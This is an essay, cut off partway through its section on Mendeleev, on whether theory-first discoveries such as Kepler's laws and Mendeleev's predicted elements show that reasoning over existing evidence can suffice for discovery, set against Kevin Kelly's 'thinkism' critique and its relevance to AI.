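# Theory-first scientific discoveries and whether reasoning over existing evidence can suffice

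## The argument from history and the claim it opposes

In a theory-first discovery, someone reaches the central claim by reasoning before anyone has tested it by experiment or observation. Five cases are the usual examples. Johannes Kepler found the laws of planetary motion in measurements by another astronomer, Tycho Brahe. Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the properties of unknown chemical elements from gaps in his periodic table. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the position of an unseen planet, Neptune, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Paul Dirac predicted the positron, a positively charged counterpart of the electron, from his equation for the electron. Albert Einstein arrived at special and then general relativity largely by working through conflicts between principles that physicists already accepted.

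People cite these cases against the necessity claim, the view that discovery requires new experiments, and in support of the sufficiency claim, the view that reasoning over existing evidence can be enough. The dispute goes back at least to Francis Bacon, who insisted in 1620 that argument could not replace observation. Artificial intelligence has revived it. An AI system trained on text has taken in much of what earlier scientists wrote but has run no experiments of its own, so it matters a good deal whether the written record still supports discoveries that nobody has made.

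### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published *Thinkism* (2008) on his blog, The Technium. *Thinkism* criticizes the Singularity, a forecast in which a smarter-than-human AI designs still smarter successors and the remaining technical problems are soon solved. Kelly thought such an AI quite possible by 2045 but denied that much would happen the day after it appeared. He used the word "thinkism" for the forecast's assumption that a problem can be solved just by thinking about it smartly enough.

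His main example is the human body. He argues that no intelligence could work out how the body functions or how a cell ages by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, because the literature does not contain enough of the right data. Somebody has to run experiments to get that data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the intelligence thinks. He also argues that thinking about past fission experiments would not yield a working fusion reactor in a day, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer simulation of a cell or an atom might run very fast, he says, but people would still have to check it against real cells or atoms, and that checking can go only as fast as the real processes.

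Kelly makes two claims here without distinguishing them. The first is that the existing evidence on ageing, fusion and particles is too thin. The second is the more general claim that without experiments and prototypes, an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results". Only the second is the necessity claim. He also grants that a superhuman AI would speed up science, so he is partly disputing how quickly discoveries would come. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later restatement on The Technium, he sums this up by saying that intelligence "is needed but is not sufficient".

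Periodic Labs, a company that builds AI systems and automated laboratories for them to run, used nearly the same words when it launched in 2025. Its launch statement, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *AI Scientists in the Lab*, says "Intelligence is necessary, but not sufficient." The company's reason, given in the next sentence, is that new knowledge arises when ideas turn out to be consistent with reality. In *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*, the trade outlet Maginative attributes the quoted sentence to Liam Fedus, one of the founders.

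The dispute is over whether intelligence is sufficient when combined with the evidence already on record. Nobody in it thinks intelligence suffices without evidence; Kepler would have got nowhere without Brahe's measurements. The reason Periodic gives for "not sufficient" does not settle the question, because a person can check an idea against old measurements as well as new ones.

*Investing in Periodic Labs*, by the venture capital firm a16z, one of the company's investors, supplies the missing step by arguing that the published data are too poor to learn from. Recorded values for formation enthalpy (the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements) are so noisy that models trained on them predict badly, and researchers rarely publish negative results. As an investor, a16z has an interest in this conclusion, but its complaint is specific and others can check it. The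 complaint concerns materials science, so it has no bearing on whether the record of planetary positions in 1600 was good enough for Kepler.

Academic versions of the claim tend to be openly qualified. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) opposes the motto of the AI company DeepMind, which was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. It argues that intelligence "as we currently understand and implement it" cannot automate progress alone, and that an artificial scientist would also need curiosity and the ability to choose to do experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes the claim only about "many" physical fields, where the decisive tests are expensive, slow and open to few people. Its example is drug discovery, where there are roughly 10<sup>33</sup> drug-like molecules, too many to test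 one by one, and nobody can speed up the experimental work at will. Unqualified versions of the claim are rarer than their opponents suggest, and Kelly's general statements come closest to one.

### The reply that the facts were already there

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, makes the argument from history before quoting at length from a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the advantages a digital mind would have over a brain, such as speed and ease of copying. It argues that on many occasions "all the pieces of a puzzle were on the table" and nobody put them together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. By the essay's dating, Indian physicians knew of inoculation against smallpox some 2,500 years before vaccination began in 1796. Craftsmen were grinding lenses 2,700 years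 ago, but nobody made microscopes or telescopes from them until the modern era. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator of about 100 BC with some thirty bronze gears, had no equal for 1,400 years. The last example is Einstein, who worked out special relativity while employed as a patent clerk.

Most of these examples are the wrong kind of case because they are inventions, such as balloons, vaccines, microscopes and geared calculators. Their delays suggest that people overlooked things they could have built. A Roman who thought of the hot-air balloon would still have had to build and test one to find out whether it flew. Special relativity is the only theory-first discovery among them, and it gets a few sentences, as an illustration of how surprising a great mind can be.

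The essay has a better argument, about how much information a conclusion requires. Any conclusion requires some minimum of evidence, but a more capable reasoner can manage with less than a weaker one. In one study, half the respondents recognized a portrait of Napoleon only six pixels by seven, which takes about 168 bits to specify. But they had seen Napoleon before, so they needed those bits only to pick him out from among faces they already knew. Similarly, a scientist can pick out an answer from very little data if they already know roughly what it may look like, but probably not otherwise.

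Much of the rest of *Think Twice* is about how an AI could do experiments faster, by running them at smaller scale or in parallel (one existing machine tests 1,536 compounds at a time) and by choosing them so well that ten would be as useful as a thousand. The author calls experimentation "certainly necessary" to scientific progress, which is far from a strong claim that reasoning over existing evidence suffices. A reader went further in the comments and proposed that a machine could pool existing data, with no experiments at all. The author asked for concrete instances in which that had led to a breakthrough, and Kepler would have been a fair example.

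Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the risks of AI, made the stronger case in *Einstein's Speed* (2008), a few months before Kelly's essay appeared. He argues that Einstein had almost no observations that called for a new theory of gravity. Einstein instead examined the known laws of physics, worked out what kind of laws they were, and inferred what a law of gravity of that kind would be. In Yudkowsky's view, Einstein was still relying on data; "he just used the data he already had, more effectively". This version of the sufficiency claim does rest on a historical case of the right kind.

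### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument from history runs as follows.

1. If every discovery needs new experiments, then nobody has ever made a discovery from existing evidence alone.
2. Kepler, Mendeleev, Le Verrier, Dirac and Einstein made discoveries by reasoning over existing evidence. (This is the historical premise.)
3. So it is false that every discovery needs new experiments.
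4. What those scientists did, an AI system trained on the written record could also do. (This is the transfer premise.)
5. So an AI system could make discoveries without new experiments.

The reasoning is valid, and its first half needs only one counterexample, because it opposes a claim about every discovery. Even if four of the five cases proved unsound on inspection, a sound fifth case would refute that claim.

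Because the argument requires so little, its conclusion is weak. If Kelly retreated from "always" to "usually", five successes, however famous, would not refute the claim, because they cannot show how often theory-first work succeeds. Estimating the hit rate, the share of theory-first proposals that turn out to be true, requires counting the failures too. Yudkowsky raises this problem himself. He notes that the names that survive in history are those of people who reasoned from the least evidence and reached the truth first, and he tells readers never to forget the cases in which armchair reasoning failed. He advises gathering every scrap of evidence one can, unless experiments are too costly or dangerous.

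Kelly could instead narrow his claim to "in this field". He could then concede all five cases and still maintain his claim about the ageing of cells, since no fact about planets or chemical elements bears on whether the biological literature is rich enough. Dirac's case comes closest to refuting him, because Kelly used subatomic particles as one of his own examples of things nobody can learn about by thinking.

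Once "always" is refuted, a sceptic can no longer dismiss a claimed discovery merely because nobody ran an experiment for it. They have to argue that the evidence on that particular question was too thin, as the investors in Periodic Labs try to do for materials.

Someone can accept the historical premise but reject the transfer premise, and so get no further than step 3 of the argument. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) accepts that Einstein reached general relativity when observations were scarce but denies that a language model could do the same.

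### Evidence, experiment and observation

The historical premise depends on what counts as existing evidence. Here it means every observation and measurement already made and available to the reasoner, whoever made it and for whatever purpose. Brahe's measurements were existing evidence for Kepler. The results of old laboratory experiments also count, so a discovery from existing evidence may owe a great deal to experiments. Gathering that evidence had already taken other people the calendar time that Kelly says nobody can skip.

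A narrow definition of "experiment" makes the necessity claim too easy to refute. In the strict sense, an experimenter intervenes by setting up conditions that would not otherwise have arisen and records what follows, while an observer only records. *Think Twice* draws this distinction, granting that looking can reveal the surface of the Moon or the cellular structure of life, while finding out how metabolism works takes trial and error. If only interventions count as experiments, much of astronomy refutes the necessity claim, since nobody can intervene on a planet. Yet the astronomer who pointed a telescope where Le Verrier had told him to look was making a new observation to answer a question, and Kelly's point about needing fresh contact with the world surely covers him. The fairer test therefore counts as a "new experiment" any experiment or observation that somebody carries out to answer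 a question already posed.

### Proposing, supporting, establishing

"Enough for a discovery" is ambiguous too. Reasoning might be enough to propose the right hypothesis, to support it (give good reason to believe it), or to establish it (settle that it is true).

Proposing usually involves abduction, which is inference to a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling fact. Zahavy follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a rule and a surprising result and infers a case, or sometimes a new rule, that would explain the result. With Neptune, the rule was Newton's law of gravity, the surprising result was that Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and the case was an unseen planet pulling on it. Only deduction guarantees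 its conclusion. The same evidence can fit two or more incompatible theories, which philosophers call underdetermination. For example, a slightly different law of gravity might also have made Uranus stray.

So a good proposal may have little support, but Yudkowsky thinks the gap is smaller than it looks. In the earlier *Einstein's Arrogance*, he measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining hypotheses. Singling out the correct hypothesis among a hundred million takes about 27 bits, because 2<sup>27</sup> is roughly 134 million. With only 20 bits, about a hundred candidates remain, and there is no basis for focusing on the correct one. Anyone who comes up with the right equations must therefore already have at least 27 bits, and it would be a strange coincidence to have exactly that many. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein probably had ample reason for confidence before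 anyone tested general relativity.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein may have been a confident theorist who got lucky. This seems to be a sound objection to reasoning from a single success. Yudkowsky replies in *Einstein's Speed* that there are too many possible theories for Einstein to have found the right one by pure chance, and that he was right several times in a row. This partly answers the objection, but the reasoning starts from a theory now known to be correct, so nobody in 1915 could have used it to tell Einstein from a confident theorist who was mistaken.

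The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests about what it takes to establish a theory. Yudkowsky notes that general relativity did not become public scientific knowledge until observers had checked a novel prediction it made. *Think Twice* likewise concedes that people will need physical experiments to verify models, however fast a machine can produce them. Some proposals in physics are still waiting to be established. Scientific American's *Lost in Thought* describes the most popular ideas for uniting quantum mechanics with relativity as lacking any experimental support, and asks whether thought alone can sustain them.

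With "thoughts but not results", Kelly seems to concede that reasoning can propose hypotheses but deny that it can do anything more. He is stricter about the living cell, where he says researchers will need masses of new data even to form the correct working hypothesis. When reasoning produces the right hypothesis and a telescope then settles the matter, one side can cite the reasoning as support and the other can cite the observation.

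## Kepler: laws found in another astronomer's measurements

Kepler's first law is that each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse, with the Sun at one of its two foci. The second, the area law, is that a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet speeds up as it nears the Sun. The third is that, across the planets, the square of the period (the time a planet takes to go round once) is proportional to the cube of the mean distance from the Sun. Kepler published the first two laws in *Astronomia Nova* (1609) and the third in *Harmonice Mundi* (1619). Nearly all the measurements behind the three laws were Brahe's.

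### The nested solids

Kepler's first theory of the planets was wrong. In 1595 he was teaching mathematics in Graz and wanted to know why there were exactly six planets, the number then known. Six planets leave five gaps, and there are exactly five regular solids. In *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (1596) he proposed that God had spaced the planets by nesting the solids between them. A cube fits inside the sphere carrying Saturn, and the sphere carrying Jupiter fits inside the cube. A tetrahedron then separates Jupiter from Mars, a dodecahedron Mars from Earth, an icosahedron Earth from Venus, and an octahedron Venus from Mercury.

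Each solid fixes the ratio between the sphere inside it and the sphere around it, which leaves almost nothing to adjust. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) compares Kepler's ratios with those from Copernicus's Sun-centred system. For Mars and Jupiter both are 0.333, and for Venus and Earth Kepler's is 0.795 and Copernicus's is 0.794. The fit is worse for Earth and Mars (0.795 against 0.757) and for Jupiter and Saturn (0.577 against 0.635). For Mercury the octahedron gave 0.577 but Copernicus's ratio was 0.723, so Kepler switched to a different sphere inside the same solid and got 0.707.

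An estimate of how often theory-first work succeeds should count this proposal as a failure. Kepler reached it, like his later results, by reasoning over existing evidence, in this case the distances in Copernicus's system. He thought well enough of it to reissue the book in 1621.

### Why Brahe had measured Mars

Kepler suspected that Copernicus's distances were inaccurate, and Brahe had the observations to correct them. Voelkel (2001) recounts in *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova* that Kepler joined Brahe near Prague in 1600, hoping for better planetary distances with which to test the solids. Brahe refused to supply them and set Kepler to work on Mars, giving him only the observations of that planet. After Brahe died in October 1601, Kepler succeeded him as imperial mathematician and kept using the data through a long quarrel with Brahe's heirs.

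According to Gingerich (2011), in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*, Brahe collected his Mars observations to decide between Ptolemy's Earth-centred system and Copernicus's, not to find the shape of an orbit. In Ptolemy's system Mars never comes closer to the Earth than the Sun does, while in Copernicus's it comes to about half the Sun's distance. Brahe tried to measure how far away Mars was by comparing its position in the evening and before dawn, when the Earth's rotation (or, as he believed, the rotation of the heavens) had changed the line of sight. The test could not have worked, because astronomers of the time put the Sun twenty times too near, and at the true distances the shift is too small to see with the naked eye. The failed campaigns did produce a long series of very precise positions of Mars.

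Sources differ on how precise Brahe's measurements were. Gingerich puts his typical error at 2 arcminutes or less (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide). Thomas Kuhn, in *Assimilation of Copernican Astronomy*, gives about 4 arcminutes for planets. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 18* (2025) gives about 10 for the observations available to Ptolemy and Copernicus, so Brahe's were perhaps three to five times as precise. Kuhn thought the scope and reliability of the whole collection mattered even more than the accuracy of single observations.

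### Eight arcminutes

Existing theories of Mars were off by as much as 5 degrees, mostly because they described the Earth's motion wrongly. Astronomers assumed that the Earth moved at a constant speed, though they let the speed of every other planet vary. Kepler thought this physically absurd. He believed that the Sun pushed the planets round and pushed harder on nearer ones, so the Earth too should speed up when it came closer. If part of the Sun's apparent change of speed over the year was a real change in the Earth's speed, the Sun had to be only about half as far from the centre of the Earth's orbit as astronomers supposed.

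He tested this by triangulation. Mars returns to the same place in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is 43 days short of two full orbits. Observations 687 days apart therefore show Mars at one place from different points on the Earth's orbit. Kepler could use the line from the Sun to Mars as a common baseline to work out where the Earth had been each time. The results scattered, but they all put the centre of the orbit roughly where he expected. By Gingerich's figures, moving the Earth's orbit cut the largest errors for Mars from nearly 5 degrees to about half a degree.

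Kepler first tried a traditional model for Mars, in which the planet moves on a circle whose centre lies some way from the Sun, and its speed varies but would seem steady from a third point, the equant. Ptolemy had put the centre exactly midway between the other two points, but Kepler left its position open. To determine the model's parameters, he used oppositions, when Mars is directly opposite the Sun in the sky and an observer on Earth sees it in the same direction as an observer on the Sun would. The standard way of correcting oppositions introduced errors of up to 7 arcminutes, according to the website Kepler's Discovery, so he recalculated twelve of them from Brahe's original records.

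Kepler fitted the model to four of the twelve observations by trial and error, in at least seventy attempts, and then checked it against the other eight. The model was as accurate as the observations themselves. George Smith, a philosopher of science, reports in his Tufts University course notes, *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), that the average discrepancy was about 50 arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute) and the largest a little over 2 arcminutes.

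The model was still false, because it gave the right directions for Mars but the wrong distances. It placed the centre of the circle a little over 0.6 of the way from the Sun to the equant. When Kepler worked out the distances separately, they placed the centre near the midpoint, where Ptolemy had put it. But when he moved the centre to the midpoint, the model's directions were off by up to 8 arcminutes. Kepler kept the original version for calculations and called it his "vicarious hypothesis" because it stood in for a true theory he did not yet have.

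Ptolemy had claimed no accuracy finer than 10 arcminutes, so an astronomer relying on the older observations would have accepted the corrected circle. Kepler trusted Brahe's accuracy and concluded that "these 8′ could not be ignored". Of all the steps in the story, this one depends most plainly on the quality of the evidence, because no amount of reasoning would have revealed the circle's error from the measurements that Copernicus used.

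### The area law, the ovals and the ellipse

Kepler had to give up either the circular orbit or the equant, and he gave up the equant first. He could not see how an empty point in space could govern a planet's motion. He replaced it with a rule based on his idea of the Sun's force, under which a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. To find how long Mars took to travel along part of its orbit, he had to add up its distances from the Sun at many small steps, which was laborious. He replaced the sum with the area between the Sun and that part of the orbit, which gave him the area law.

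Kepler knew that the two rules were not the same. In a short time a planet sweeps out a thin triangle. The triangle's area is half the planet's distance from the Sun times the distance the planet moves at right angles to the line from the Sun. If the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, then the sideways part of its speed, rather than its whole speed, is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. The two rules agree exactly at the nearest and farthest points of the orbit, where all the motion is sideways. For the Earth the difference was too small to matter, so Kepler used the area law as a convenient approximation, though it turned out to be the true law.

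When Kepler applied the area law to Mars on a circular orbit, errors of about 8 arcminutes appeared again. They were largest at the octants, an eighth of the way round from the ends of the orbit's long axis. The calculated planet moved too fast near the ends of the orbit and too slowly along the sides. Because a planet must sweep equal areas in equal times, taking some area away from the sides would correct this, and would make the orbit an oval. Triangulated distances confirmed that the sides bowed inwards, but were too rough to show by how much.

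Kepler next tried an egg-shaped oval that a small additional circular motion of the planet would produce. It was so hard to calculate with that he approximated it by an ellipse. The errors at the octants were again about 8 arcminutes, but in the opposite direction. The circle was too wide and this ellipse too narrow by about the same amount, so the true orbit had to lie halfway between them. At the sides, the ellipse was narrower than the circle by 858 parts in 100,000, so the true orbit had to be narrower than the circle by half that, or 429 parts.

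By his own account he then stumbled on the number 1.00429 in another calculation. It was the distance from the Sun to the side of the circle, in units of the circle's radius. Shortening that distance to exactly one radius would pull the orbit in by the required amount. Generalized to the whole orbit, this gave a rule for the distance of Mars from the Sun:

distance = *a*(1 + *e* cos *x*)

Here *a* is the radius of the circle, *e* is the Sun's offset from the centre as a fraction of *a* (about 0.093 for Mars), and *x* is an angle measured at the centre from the point farthest from the Sun. The rule gives distances but not the directions in which to plot them. Kepler's first choice of direction gave a "puffy-cheeked" curve, which he rejected. His second gave an exact ellipse.

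The formula also shows why nobody had noticed the ellipse before. The Sun is 9.3 per cent off centre in the orbit of Mars, but the orbit is only 0.43 per cent narrower than it is long, so it looks like a circle with the Sun off centre. Kepler's final theory matched 28 of Brahe's observations with an average discrepancy under 3 arcminutes and a maximum under 6.

### How much of the ellipse was in the data

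The data showed that the orbit was an oval of roughly the ellipse's width, but Gingerich notes that several of the ovals Kepler tried could have fitted the observations equally well. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, the puffy-cheeked curve was one of them, and Kepler rejected it because of a mistake in his own calculation. His correspondent David Fabricius built a theory entirely from circular motions, and its orbit seemed to differ imperceptibly from the ellipse. Kepler attacked the theory savagely and broke off the correspondence.

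Kepler chose the ellipse for physical reasons. He had read William Gilbert's work on magnets and imagined that the turning Sun swept the planets round magnetically while alternately attracting and repelling them. The resulting smooth in-and-out motion would give his distance rule, which in turn gave the ellipse. He saw no comparable cause for the other curves. His physics was badly wrong, since he had no concept of inertia and thought a planet would stop if nothing pushed it. So a false theory led him to choose the right curve from several that the evidence allowed. This is awkward for Yudkowsky's argument that anyone who picks out the correct hypothesis must already have had enough evidence to do so. Newton was only a little unfair when he wrote that Kepler knew the orbit to be oval and "guest it to be elliptical".

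Smith defends Kepler against the charge of guessing. In the Tufts University notes, he treats the area law as a working hypothesis. He argues that Kepler was entitled to adopt it because it let him get a definite answer from inexact data and because he kept checking that answer in other ways. Smith concludes that astronomers in 1609 would have been right to accept the ellipse provisionally. This seems fair, and "provisionally" matters because, in the terms used earlier, Kepler had proposed the right law and supported it well without establishing it.

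His published argument also looks tidier than the work behind it. Voelkel describes the narrative of *Astronomia Nova* as a "rhetorical pseudohistory", which Kepler arranged so that he would appear to turn to physics only after the traditional models had failed, but he had been thinking about the Sun's force since before he met Brahe. More seriously, William Donahue, who translated the book into English, reported in *Kepler's Fabricated Figures* (1988) that Kepler had computed a set of positions for Mars from the elliptical theory and then presented them as independent confirmation of the ellipse.

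Donahue's finding removes one of the checks Kepler claimed to have made. It does not affect Brahe's observations, which other people could compare with the ellipse. But readers in 1609 had no access to most of those observations, so they had to trust Kepler that the ellipse matched them.

William Whewell and John Stuart Mill disagreed about what Kepler had contributed. In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840), Whewell held that a discovery requires the mind to supply a conception that binds the facts together. Kepler supplied the ellipse that connected Brahe's positions of Mars. Mill replied in *A System of Logic* (1843) that the ellipse was already in the facts and that Kepler had described it. He compared Kepler to a sailor who follows a coast back to his starting point and declares the land an island. The sailor needs the idea of an island, but he does not add it to the land.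 For Mill, the only real inference was that Mars had followed the same ellipse between the observations and would keep to it in future.

The details of the case favour Whewell. Nobody saw the orbit of Mars the way Mill's sailor sees the coast. Brahe recorded directions from a moving Earth, and Kepler had to work out the Earth's own orbit before he could turn any of them into a point in space. Even then, several curves passed close enough to the points. Mill was right that the planet's path does not depend on anyone's conception of it, and his account does suit the finding that the orbit was an oval, which the triangulated distances supported regardless of Kepler's ideas about magnets. On either view, Kepler needed no new observations to reach the ellipse.

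### The third law and Tao's reading of Kepler

Kepler had been looking for a link between the planets' periods and distances since 1596. His first formula gave a ratio of 0.574 for the distances of Jupiter and Saturn, close to Copernicus's 0.572, but it gave 0.563 for Mercury and Venus, where Copernicus had 0.500. On 8 March 1618 he found that the ratio of any two planets' periods equals the ratio of their mean distances raised to the power 3/2. Squaring both sides gives the usual form, in which *T*<sup>2</sup>/*a*<sup>3</sup> is the same for every planet.

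Mars, for example, has a period of 687 days, or 1.881 years, and the square of 1.881 is 3.54. Its mean distance from the Sun is 1.524 times the Earth's, and the cube of 1.524 is also 3.54. The figures below use modern values for all six planets Kepler knew, with the Earth's distance and the year as units.

| Planet | Mean distance *a* | Period *T* | *a*<sup>3</sup> | *T*<sup>2</sup> | *T*<sup>2</sup>/*a*<sup>3</sup> |
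|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.3871 | 0.2408 | 0.0580 | 0.0580 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.7233 | 0.6152 | 0.3784 | 0.3785 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.5237 | 1.8808 | 3.5375 | 3.5374 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 140.9 | 140.7 | 0.999 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.448 | 867.4 | 867.2 | 1.000 |

The small shortfall for Jupiter is mostly real. Newton's theory gives the exact relation, which includes the planet's mass as well as the Sun's, and Jupiter's mass is about a thousandth of the Sun's.

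The third law is much easier than the ellipse to read off a table, and computer programs have since recovered it from the same two columns. But astronomers had to infer the distances from theories of the orbits, so that column is not raw data. Smith's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (Tufts University, 2014) describes the fit with Kepler's own numbers as impressive but imperfect, with a noticeable discrepancy for Venus. Kepler later found that the law also held for Jupiter's four known moons, to within about 30 per cent.

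The mathematician Terence Tao discussed Kepler's work with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a March 2026 interview, *Terence Tao*. Patel suggested that Kepler was like a language model running at high temperature, a setting that makes its output more random. Such a model could try odd relationships for twenty years, and one success would be enough if there were data like Brahe's to check it against. Tao agreed that Kepler must have gone through many ideas, including some he never published. But he said that ideas need an equal amount of verification, "otherwise it's slop", and that Brahe deserves celebrating as well as Kepler. Tao thinks AI has made ideas almost effortless to produce, so checking them is now the harder part.

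Tao also thinks Kepler was lucky with the third law, since six data points are too few to be reliable. He compares it with the rule that Johann Bode later fitted to the same planetary distances. Bode's rule correctly predicted the distances of Uranus and Ceres, the first asteroid, but failed badly for Neptune. The comparison is a good one because an astronomer in 1790 could not have told from the two tables of numbers which rule was the coincidence. Kepler called his law "absolutely certain and exact", which contradicts Tao's guess that he felt he had to be tentative.

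Tao's account fits Kepler's nested solids and third law better than it fits his work on Mars. In the Mars work, Kepler chose each curve because he could imagine a cause for it, rather than trying relationships at random, and he used the size and direction of each error to decide what to change next. He used Brahe's data to guide the search as well as to filter its results.

### New observations, before and after

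Kepler made some observations to answer questions of his own. If the Sun lay nearer the centre of the Earth's orbit than astronomers thought, the Sun's apparent width should vary less over the year, and he built an instrument to measure it. He used a ratio of 30 to 31 between the smallest and largest widths, which implies an offset of about 0.016, close to the 0.018 he had adopted. Gingerich says the results were less convincing than Kepler had hoped, and that Giovanni Domenico Cassini confirmed the effect only half a century later. Kepler's argument did not depend on these new measurements, because triangulation from Brahe's records had already given the same answer.

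Kepler based his first law on his study of Mars and extended it to the other planets by analogy. He did so because Brahe's data could distinguish an ellipse from an off-centre circle only for Mars, as Smith points out in the second set of Tufts University notes. In the decade after 1609, nobody else adopted both the ellipse and the area law.

In 1627 Kepler published the *Rudolphine Tables*, from which astronomers could calculate where any planet would be on a given date. He used them to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631, and he urged astronomers to watch for it. Kepler died in 1630, but on the predicted day Pierre Gassendi projected the Sun's image through a telescope in Paris and saw a small black dot. It was so much smaller than he expected that he took it for a sunspot until he noticed how fast it was moving.

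Kepler's tables misplaced Mercury by roughly a quarter of a degree, while those based on Copernicus were out by about 5 degrees. Mercury was a demanding test because its orbit is the most elongated of the six planets then known. One transit could not show that the orbit was exactly an ellipse, or that Copernicus was right rather than Brahe, since Mercury circles the Sun in both their systems. But the prediction was a public success that astronomers could judge without working through *Astronomia Nova* or trusting its figures, and the accuracy of the tables began to win them over in the years that followed. There was no reason to think the ellipse was exactly right, rather than very close, until 1687, when Newton showed that it follows from a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

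## Mendeleev: elements predicted from gaps in a table

Dmitri Mendeleev, a chemist in St Petersburg, used existing evidence to predict elements that nobody had observed, whereas Kepler had described planetary motions that astronomers had watched for centuries. In 1869 Mendeleev arranged the known elements in a table, left some places empty and claimed that undiscovered elements belonged there. By 1886 chemists had found the three he described in most detail, and most of their properties were close to his predictions, but he also predicted many elements that do not exist.

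### The evidence in 1869

Mendeleev ordered the roughly sixty known elements by atomic weight, the mass of an atom on a scale where hydrogen is 1. Chemists could not weigh an atom, but they could measure how much of one element combined with another. In water, 8 grams of oxygen combine with 1 gram of hydrogen. If a water molecule has one atom of each, oxygen's atomic weight is 8. If it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, oxygen's atomic weight is 16. The calculated weights therefore depended on chemical formulas, which chemists disagreed about.

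Chemists met at Karlsruhe in 1860 to agree on atomic weights and failed. But the Italian chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro argued there for weights based on Avogadro's principle that equal volumes of gases contain equal numbers of molecules, and within a few years chemists had adopted his weights. Mendeleev was in the audience, and in his 1889 lecture *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements* he said that nobody could have discovered the law without Cannizzaro's weights. On the new scale potassium is 39 and calcium 40, rubidium 85 and strontium 87, and caesium 133 and barium 137, so each of these alkali metals comes just before an alkaline earth metal. On the older scale calcium, strontium and barium had half those weights, so the pattern did not appear.

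Chemists had also sorted many elements into families, such as that of chlorine, bromine and iodine, and noticed that atomic weights rose fairly regularly within a family. New work in the 1860s on rare elements such as vanadium and niobium showed which families these elements resembled. Mendeleev called his periodic law "a direct outcome of the stock of generalisations and established facts" of that decade.

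Other chemists came close to Mendeleev's table using the same facts. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, note that the German chemist Lothar Meyer had essentially the same table. In 1864 William Odling left spaces that two of Mendeleev's three elements would later fill, and John Newlands predicted an element of atomic weight 73. Several people found nearly the same pattern independently, so the evidence probably pointed to it quite strongly.

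### Gaps and corrected weights

Mendeleev listed the elements by atomic weight and began a new row when their properties started to repeat, so that similar elements shared a column. The next known element after zinc (65) was arsenic (75). The next place in the table was under aluminium, but arsenic behaves like phosphorus, two columns further on, so he put it under phosphorus and left gaps under aluminium and silicon. He named the missing elements eka-aluminium and eka-silicon, from the Sanskrit for "one". He left a third gap, between calcium and titanium, for an element he called eka-boron.

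Some known elements did not fit the table, and Mendeleev changed their atomic weights. He worked through the case of indium in *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements* (1871), the long paper that set out his predictions. The amount of indium that combined with a standard amount of oxygen gave a figure of 38. Indium's atomic weight had to be 38 multiplied by its valence, the number of bonds its atom forms, but the valence was uncertain.

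- With a valence of 1, the weight is 38, but potassium (39) already has that place.
- With 2, it is 76, and the second column has no room between zinc (65) and strontium (87).
- With 3, it is 114, and the third column has a gap between cadmium (112) and tin (118).
- With 4, it is 152, but the gap in the fourth column needs about 162.
- With 5, it is 190, which does not fit between tantalum (182) and bismuth (208), whose oxides are also more acidic.

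Mendeleev reasoned that indium's atomic weight had to be 114. Later measurements of its specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given mass of it, supported this value. By similar reasoning, he reduced beryllium's atomic weight from about 14 to 9.4 and doubled uranium's from 120 to 240.

Mendeleev kept his table when published atomic weights didn't fit it and questioned the weights, whereas Kepler had given up circular orbits when they disagreed with Brahe's data. For indium, beryllium and uranium, Mendeleev accepted the measured combining weights and disputed only the valence by which chemists had multiplied them to get atomic weights. For other elements, he rejected the measurements themselves. The published weights of osmium (200), platinum (198) and gold (196) were in the reverse of the order his table required. New measurements in the 1880s gave 191, 196 and 197, which matched his order.

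Mendeleev was wrong about tellurium's atomic weight. Tellurium belongs before iodine by its chemistry but is slightly heavier, so he lowered its atomic weight from 128 to 125. In the 1889 lecture he reported that the chemist Bohuslav Brauner had measured it again and found about 125. On the evidence available then, the correction looked like a success, but the modern value is 127.6.

### Working out eka-silicon

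Mendeleev stated that an element's properties are roughly the average of those of its four neighbours, two in its row and two in its column. He tested this rule on the atomic weight of selenium, whose neighbours are sulphur (32), tellurium (127.5), arsenic (75) and bromine (80). Their average is 78.6, and the measured weight was 79.

The similar elements in eka-silicon's column were silicon (28) and tin (118), and arsenic (75) was to its right. The place to its left was also a gap, so the nearest known element on that side was zinc (65).

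(28 + 118 + 65 + 75) / 4 = 286 / 4 = 71.5

If his own estimate of 68 for eka-aluminium replaces zinc, the average is 72.25. He published 72.

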